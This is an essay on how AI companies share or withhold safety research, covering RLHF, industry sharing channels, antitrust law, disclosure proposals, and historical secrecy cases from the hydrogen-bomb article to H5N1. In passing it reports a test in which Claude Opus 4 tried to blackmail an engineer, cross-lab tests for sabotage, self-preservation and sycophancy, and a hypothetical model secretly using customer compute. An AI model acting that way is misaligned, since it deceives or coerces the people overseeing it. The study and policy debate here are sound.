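
Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made up facts about half as often in tasks where they should have used only a supplied text. Applying the method to the largest model took about 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

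OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT's success brought a lot of money and talent into AI, so a method intended to make models do what people want probably also sped up the race to build stronger ones. Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that companies would have found other ways to make their models usable and that researchers needed basic methods before they could work on harder safety problems. We can't tell how much later a product like ChatGPT would have appeared without RLHF.

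Sharing a safety method can reduce the expected number of accidents if other developers use it. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and one finds a method that halves its risk. If it keeps the method secret, the expected number of accidents is 4 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.045 a year. If all five use the method, this falls to 5 × 0.005 = 0.025.

Suppose the method also helps the other four build more powerful models, which multiplies their underlying risk by g. The expected number of accidents with sharing is then 0.005 + 4 × 0.005 × g, so sharing reduces the risk if g is less than 2. But if two of the four use the method only to improve their products and get no safety benefit, sharing increases the risk once g exceeds about 1.33.

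The case for sharing a safety method depends on how many competitors would use it for safety and on how much it would speed up their AI development. Methods that make models both safer and more useful have the advantage that competitors have a commercial reason to adopt them, as they did with RLHF. Competitors might ignore a method that made their models safer but less useful.

### What is known about unpublished work

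In a post about its joint tests with OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledged that companies like itself do a significant fraction of the work on alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. It wrote that companies publish this work after significant delays or not at all, which makes it easier for them to overlook problems. This is the best evidence available, because Anthropic was describing its own field and had little to gain from the admission. But it gave no figures, and it was describing only these evaluations, not all safety research.

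The evidence about OpenAI comes from former staff. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had many people working on safety but did not publish most of their work. A former policy researcher said anonymously that staff needed more approvals than in earlier years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI dissolved that team in 2024, so that account may be out of date.

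Google DeepMind's publication embargo covered strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, not safety research in particular. Former researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had also become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than competitors'. But that same month, DeepMind published a detailed account of its approach to the safety of advanced AI.

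Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy. One said in 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said in 2025 that staff were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

These accounts come from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, and some are several years old. They suggest that all three companies have unpublished safety work, but they don't show how much of it matters or how much the companies withhold on purpose. Some of it may be minor or unsuccessful, and some may be unpublished because nobody had time to write it up.

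For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Those working in industry said their companies relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback for important safety decisions, rather than published benchmarks. The study can't show how frontier laboratories in general test for catastrophic risks, because it had only five participants and their work covered subjects such as mental health and bias.

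Publishing a safety claim makes it easier for outsiders to see what is missing from it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use Claude Mythos Preview as an example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute each published an evaluation. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so outsiders could not repeat the tests behind its conclusions. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

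### Reasons for withholding

A safety method can be commercially valuable, as RLHF was. Business customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak data, so a company can profit from knowing how to build them. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed employees of self-driving car companies in 2025 and found that some similarly saw safety knowledge from crash data as a competitive advantage.

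AI companies have a weaker commercial motive to withhold research on catastrophic risks. A bank that chooses a safer supplier gets the full benefit of fewer everyday errors, but only a tiny share of the benefit from a lower chance of a global disaster. The bank therefore has little reason to pay extra to lower that chance, and an AI company loses fewer sales by sharing the research. But the same method may serve both purposes. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks wastes the customer's money and may also be a sign of more serious danger.

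Publishing unfavourable safety results can also hurt the company that publishes them. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. Much of the press coverage was about Claude, although Anthropic's later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A company that expects to be hurt by publishing such results may test or publish less.

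Companies may also worry about the legal consequences of publishing. A published finding could help someone sue the company by showing that it knew about a flaw. A regulator might also require every developer to use a published safety method, which would be good for the public but which the company may not want.

Caution is sometimes a good reason to withhold safety research. Attackers may use a published jailbreak before the developer can fix the model, and a list of questions for testing whether a model will help with biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Publishing a test can also ruin it if the questions end up in later models' training data.

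These reasons justify different kinds of secrecy. Concern about attackers may justify withholding working attacks until the developer has fixed the problem, but it usually doesn't justify hiding the fact that the safeguards failed. Commercial value is a reason to withhold a useful method, but people who face the risks shouldn't give it much weight. A laboratory that declines to publish doesn't have to say which reason applies.

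### Channels for sharing

Publishing safety research reaches the most people, including academics and small developers, and lets anyone check the work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of more than 45 specialists, who thought openness could improve safety through independent scrutiny and shared tools. Its examples include Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's tools for studying what happens inside its open-weight Gemma models. Most other channels reach fewer people and carry information a company would not publish.

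#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to get into a company's systems
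- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

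The Forum has a strong interest in calling its own scheme a success, and the update leaves out how often members shared anything and whether any of them changed a model as a result. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of how the sharing worked were public. The three categories also mostly cover dangers, so a member could comply and still keep its best training method for safety to itself.

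The Frontier Model Forum (2026) accepts that companies need more encouragement to share. In a paper on reporting incidents, it called for clearer rules and protections and suggested that developers could also brief government agencies informally about new capabilities or early test results.

#### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

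The tests used simulated situations to check whether models would cooperate with misuse, commit sabotage, try to preserve themselves, or agree with users who were wrong (sycophancy). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned, but there were clear problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most reliably. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

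The exercise suggests that unpublished tests can be useful to others, since each company learned something about its own models from tests it had not designed. But both companies tested only publicly available models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so some results described models it was already replacing. Testing models before release would give a company more chance to fix problems, but it would also show a competitor what the company was about to launch.

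Cooperation between AI companies increased in 2026. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in September that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* (BusinessToday) reported that they were also discussing an industry standards body.

#### Deeper access for outside researchers

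Outside researchers can do some safety work without reading a company's internal papers if they get enough access to its models. *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists forms of help, including early access, fine-tuning, versions of a model without the usual refusals, and a view of its internal calculations. Companies can also offer free use and mentoring.

That list also records what companies had done by around 2024. OpenAI had let some academics fine-tune GPT-4 and had given a few safety researchers early access to it. Anthropic offered free use and mentoring but had given only one outside researcher deeper access. Google DeepMind had published its tests for dangerous capabilities and released tools for its smaller open models, but had given no deep access to its frontier models. Microsoft and xAI had done nothing on the list.

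François and colleagues point out that some standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy require the probabilities behind its decisions. A researcher who receives only a yes or no can't calculate these measures. Providing the probabilities would reveal much less than providing the weights, though it could make distillation easier.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators such as METR work inside frontier companies with access similar to an employee's. They would see training processes and safety practices as well as finished models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring in outside evaluators too. Evaluators could find important unpublished work, but other researchers would benefit only if the evaluators could report it. Access that depends on a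 company's or government's goodwill can also be lost, as the UK AI Security Institute found that month.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Companies say competition law discourages them from working together on safety. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

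The antitrust risk depends on what companies share or agree to. Sharing a list of jailbreaks carries little risk because it reveals little about prices or product plans. A joint promise to pause development is much riskier, because courts have long objected to competitors' agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty can still deter companies. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025.

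Felstead discusses four remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so he suggests a narrow exception for temporary pauses linked to specific dangers.
- Congress could create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.
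- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could restore and update their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review, a statement of how it views a particular plan.

The two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued the guidelines by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. That commentary also gives the main argument for caution. A company that helps set the safety threshold for a new kind of model can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Companies could therefore use a shared safety rule to keep competitors out, even if the rule also prevents some accidents.

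Officials have been sceptical about an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were enough, and Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said those laws do not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier laboratory that had a concern.

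The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Anthropic proposed a limited one, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the three companies didn't need it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection.

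Antitrust law is a reasonable explanation for companies' caution about joint pauses and private exchanges of product plans. But a company that publishes a safety method on its own makes no agreement with a competitor, so antitrust law doesn't explain well why safety methods go unpublished.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that developers should show outsiders much more than their safety papers. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

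Kokotajlo estimated that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected the gap to grow as AI took over more of the research and fewer people needed to know about the work. A few dozen people might then be responsible for checking whether the world's most powerful system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

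He thinks such a group would probably make a serious mistake. Its members would be in a hurry, would have reasons to believe their methods had worked, and might be dealing with a system that hid its faults. Even if the system were safe, they would have enormous power over everyone else and be tempted to abuse it.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make competitors race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects foreign spies to learn what is happening even if the public doesn't. His example is the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

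He doesn't want companies to publish weights. He proposes that once models reach a certain level, companies should:

- publish the scores of their best internal models
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model that staff still use, under close monitoring
- publish a safety case, a document explaining why the company thinks it isn't endangering the public, and invite comments on it
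- let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and their safety cases. He admits that it would help some bad actors and that the same small group would still make the final decisions. He is less confident in these measures than in his general argument.

Critics of the proposal think it would reveal a lot, even without weights or code. Published scores show competitors which kinds of research are working and help them raise money. Ten thousand users could also collect many of the model's answers for distillation, although monitoring and limits on use would reduce this risk. Openness might favour less careful companies if careful developers shared what they knew and the others did not.

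Secrecy could still reduce risk if the leading developer used a longer lead to test its models properly. If it developed them just as quickly, secrecy would only exclude people who might find its mistakes.

Events in 2026 partly support Kokotajlo. Anthropic and OpenAI both used models internally that outsiders couldn't use or study, but both companies disclosed that these models existed, so outsiders could ask about them.

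### The disclosure ladder

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, a laboratory could publish the evidence for a safety claim while protecting the dangerous details. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares this with drug companies, which publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. He proposes four levels of disclosure:

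| Level | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Publishes its code, its testing procedure, overall results and, where the law allows, its data |
| L1, public with redactions | Publishes the work but removes dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks, and records why |
| L2, controlled access | Shows sensitive material to vetted outsiders who repeat the work or try to break it |
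| L3, delayed release | Announces now what it is withholding and why, and publishes it once the risk has fallen |

The burden also increases with the importance of the claim. For an early idea, researchers would mainly need to label speculation and state what they don't know. To claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure, they would need an independent replication or a serious outside attempt to disprove the claim. A claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all of Navaie's standards, unless a committee approved an exception for dangerous information.

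That committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert. It would have to write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applied, and when to review the decision. The public would see a short record with the members' names. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would then review it.

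Navaie allows laboratories to protect trade secrets, but the committee's questions are about misuse. A company that wanted to withhold a harmless training method for commercial reasons would have no honest answer to the first question. The procedure would make it harder for companies to present commercial secrecy as caution, provided the outside members were independent enough to object.

The proposal responds to a real weakness in the field. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, OpenAI's GPT-4 report scored zero for both transparency and independent verification.

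If only one laboratory adopted these rules, it would pay for extra work that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore wants journals, funders or regulators to require the rules. He suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on independent attempts to refute important claims.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, to apply stricter rules to papers that claim a frontier model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A paper that only reported a score would be exempt unless its authors used the score to support such a claim. But the rules would cover any paper that tested for certain dangerous abilities, including help with weapons and autonomous hacking, regardless of how much computing power the model had used.

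Authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it and the exact version of the model they tested. They would also say whether they tested the model alone or with the filters and monitoring that users encounter. These details matter because a company might test one version and release another.

Vishwarupe and colleagues divide claims into three groups. For a public claim, authors would publish enough for others to repeat the test. For a controlled claim, they would show sensitive evidence to a confidential panel and publish a summary. The third group covers claims whose evidence they couldn't show even to the panel. They could mention these results as background but could not use them to argue that the model was safe enough to release.

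For example, a laboratory might claim that its model is safe enough to release because an RLHF-like method has stopped it from giving dangerous help with biological weapons.

| Material | Under the disclosure ladder | Under the NeurIPS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless test questions, scoring rules and results | Publish | Publish |
| Dangerous test questions and answers | Redact, show to vetted outsiders or publish later, with a public record of the decision | Show to the panel and publish a summary |
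| Training settings, reward model and the model before training | Publish, or give to vetted outsiders so that they can repeat the work | Publish, or show to the panel if they are sensitive |
| Evidence that no outsider may see | Get committee approval for an exception and set a date or condition for review | Keep secret, but drop the claim that the evidence shows the model is safe enough |

The reward model would probably be the hardest item for a company to give up. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, companies almost never release one, and a competitor could use it to train its own product. A controlled review would protect it from competitors better than publication, but only if the reviewers kept it secret.

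The panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI institutes. Members could not review work by anyone they had collaborated with in the past five years. The panel would begin as a pilot in the second year and review at most five papers per conference, which is very few, since twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and each framework contained several claims. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how far others could check them, and the conference could reject authors who misused the confidential route.

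One objection is that companies would stop submitting such papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility that peer review gives them, and that a refusal to show evidence even in confidence is informative. This argument holds for research papers but not for most release decisions. Anthropic made its main safety claims about Fable 5 in a system card, and OpenAI documents its models in safety reports and web pages, so neither company would have needed the conference's approval.

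Both proposals also apply only when someone makes a claim. A laboratory that found a useful safety method and told nobody would have nothing to submit to NeurIPS and no restriction to record. Navaie's rules could cover some of this undisclosed work if regulators applied them to the decision to release a model, because a company would then have to show why it thought the model was safe.

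## How governments and scientists have handled dangerous knowledge before

The review panels in Navaie's ladder and the NeurIPS proposal do not exist yet, but American judges, agencies and advisory boards have ruled on dangerous knowledge since the 1940s. Their record is the nearest thing to a test of whether public bodies can make these decisions well.

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "knowledge-control regime" for an arrangement that determines who may have a piece of knowledge, who must share it and who must keep it secret. Examples include military classification, patents and a therapist's duty of confidentiality. A regime can also rest on custom, such as AI researchers' habit of posting code with their papers. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* applies the idea to AI research, including the staged release of GPT-2, and compares regimes by their aims, their basis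 for control and their knowledge of the risk. A public body that restricts knowledge needs a way to make people comply and enough information to judge when a restriction is warranted.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. This information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from its creation, even if a private scientist produces it without government money (National Research Council, *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy*, 1996).

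In February 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Freelance writer Howard Morland had written it using publicly available sources, and the magazine wanted to show that government secrecy was futile. Two officials decided that much of the article was Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued.

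Judge Robert Warren had to decide whether the article would help another country build a bomb. His ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979) describes many sworn statements from scientists who disagreed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, wrote for the government that the article contained design ideas missing from the public literature. Other experts, quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, thought an independent panel might well conclude that competent scientists could work from public documents. Warren considered appointing neutral experts but decided they would only add more opinions.

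Judge Robert Warren accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he thought The Progressive's article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. He also cited a "disparity of risk": if he wrongly silenced the magazine, the mistake could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He offered both sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. They didn't agree, and on 26 March 1979 he banned publication of the disputed material.

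The disparity of risk is a good reason for caution, but it can't settle a case alone, because officials could then win any case by describing a terrible enough disaster. A possible catastrophe outweighs the right to publish only if publication makes it noticeably more likely, and Warren had no reliable way to estimate that.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban because it had learned that the government had mistakenly declassified two reports on hydrogen bombs, at least one of which contained all three key ideas in the article. Both had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, for several years. In a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren kept the ban. He held that an official's mistake did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and said he couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read them.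 The ban may therefore have protected ideas that other countries already knew.

The case ended because other publications printed similar information. The government dropped it, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeal court ruled on whether Warren was right. There is no public evidence that the article helped anyone build a hydrogen bomb, but a country that had used it would have been unlikely to say so.

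### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The National Security Agency dominated American research on codes until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful new methods. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break. But banks and other businesses needed encryption, so too much secrecy could also have made the country less secure.

The first attempts at control went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its conference might break arms export law. The conference went ahead, though some graduate students had their supervisors present their work. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) also describes how George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, sought a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him not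 to disclose how it worked and threatened him with two years in prison if he did. It gave no reason or end date and didn't say how he could appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

According to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984), a Justice Department memorandum of May 1978 concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the rules stayed in place.

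In 1980 the American Council on Education, at the request of the NSA's director, brought together a group of nine that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. None of them had sought a security clearance for the work. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary procedure:

1. The author sends a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
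2. The NSA returns it promptly with any changes it wants and explains them as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal decide whether to comply.

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He thought nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

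Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. In 1984, Pierce judged the scheme a failure and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored". The National Research Council was more positive in 1996, reporting that the scheme was still running, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

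These accounts are partly compatible. Authors who expect no trouble are the most likely to volunteer, so a scheme can have few disputes because it misses the difficult papers. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, particularly because journals considered papers while the agency was still reading them.

The NSA also tried to influence which research got funded. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic research, let the NSA comment on grant proposals but refused to accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA warned that work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could seriously damage national security if they published it. The two had helped invent RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of online commerce. The NSF funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to hold back any potentially secret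 results for up to 60 days while officials checked them.

### Export controls and code as speech

US arms export rules treated encryption software as a munition. In the mid-1990s most products with keys longer than 40 bits still needed an export licence from the State Department. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key, then the American standard, has 65,536 times as many. Products that were easy to export were therefore much easier to break than those using the standard key length.

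Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. The department replied that he would need one to export the program's source code, a paper about the method or instructions in English. He sued after a long and fruitless correspondence.

In 1996 President Clinton moved control of most civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but Bernstein still needed a licence to put his code on the internet. The new rules let people export source code printed in a book without a licence, but not the same code on a floppy disk. Officials judged whether each export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department but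 not to a court.

In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, holding that source code is a form of expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can make a computer do something. The judges replied that a practical function doesn't remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

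The judges then found that the encryption rules failed a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Under that test, a licensing scheme for speech must have a short, fixed time limit and quick review by a court, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression.

The Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favour that September, after a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case, so the opinion no longer stood as precedent. The rehearing never took place. In January 2000, more than seven years after Bernstein first asked about a licence in 1992, the Commerce Department changed its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption code if they notified the government. Over those years the rules also encouraged self-censorship. Software companies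 told the National Research Council that they avoided criticising the export rules in public because they depended on the officials who applied them.

### NSDD-189 and federally funded research

Officials used the arms export rules against other sciences too. In August 1982, the organisers of an optical engineering conference in San Diego withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers under threat of penalties, according to Pierce. The government worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study that year found that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor source of the leaks.

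In 1985, President Reagan issued a one-page directive, NSDD-189, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It applied to "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Such research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government had to classify the work. The agency funding a project would decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant, and would review that decision periodically. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House said the policy addressed a widespread concern that controls on technology could restrain the free exchange of science.

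The directive set up no appeal, but it let scientists know before they began whether their work could be restricted, which many of them valued more. Officials could no longer invent restrictions for unclassified papers that made them uneasy. However, the directive still allowed restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its accompanying memorandum left a loophole for renewed control. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy, as AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reports.

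A policy of either classifying research or leaving it open works well when officials can foresee what a project will find, but it gives them few options when scientists on an unclassified project produce something alarming.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, separately made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

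The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security specialists, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. This advice was not binding, and because the research was unclassified, the government could only ask the journals to follow it.

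Opposition to withholding the details grew over the next three months. Some scientists argued that countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed the details to watch for dangerous mutations. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. Meanwhile, leading flu researchers began a 60-day pause on such experiments, which they extended to a year. Officials also struggled to find a workable way to give the details only to approved scientists.

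In late March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and heard new evidence, some of it classified. Fouchier had clarified that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. This time the board voted to recommend full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to favour that result. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he obtained under protest. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

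The first manuscripts left the board's members unsure how dangerous the virus was, but they had to advise on publication anyway. The board was right to change its mind after seeing better evidence. However, it reviewed the work only after it was finished, when several laboratories, two journals and the board itself already had the results.

### Pathogen research since 2024

The U.S. government then shifted from controlling publication to controlling funding. It stopped paying for some of these experiments in 2014, resumed in 2017 with extra review, and issued a broader policy in May 2024. A year later President Trump ordered that policy replaced and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily.

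The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In the policy, the United States Government (2026) holds that scientists should not do some research anywhere, under any circumstances, and bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that these include the kind Fouchier and Kawaoka did.

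Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the stages that borderline projects go through. The university weighs the risks and benefits and plans how to reduce the risks, and then an independent body reviews the project for the whole government. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but the new policy can apply to any biological agent. Researchers and institutions that break it can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

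The broader scope makes it harder to exploit gaps in a list but also harder to know what is allowed. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so the suspensions seem to have halted work that has little to do with the danger that prompted them.

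Other infectious disease experts fear the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

The policy places few restrictions on AI. Researchers may still use federal money for purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a threat. Federal money could therefore pay for a program that designs a more contagious virus, but not for making the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group from several agencies will monitor the use of AI in biology.

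### How the regimes compare

Congress saw early on that these problems were related. A single report by the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered secret inventions, cryptography and atomic data. The table compares the five regimes by their power to control, their knowledge of the risk and the chance to appeal.

| Regime | Basis for control | Who assessed the risk | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
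| Atomic Energy Act in the *Progressive* case | Statute and court order | A judge, from experts' conflicting statements | To a higher court, which never ruled |
| Voluntary cryptography review | Authors' consent | The NSA | To a committee of five |
| Encryption export rules from 1996 | Licences | Commerce officials, with other agencies | Within the department only |
| NSDD-189 | Classification of funded work | The agency paying for it | None in the directive |
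| H5N1 review | Advice to the journals | Scientists and security specialists | No formal route, but the board looked again |

The regimes with the most legal power did not have the best knowledge of the risk. Judge Warren could ban an article, but he had to choose between physicists who disagreed about its danger. The NSA understood cryptography better than any other agency, yet under the voluntary scheme it could only ask researchers to cooperate. It also had an interest in keeping other people's codes weak, which is a good reason to give outsiders most of the seats on an appeal committee.

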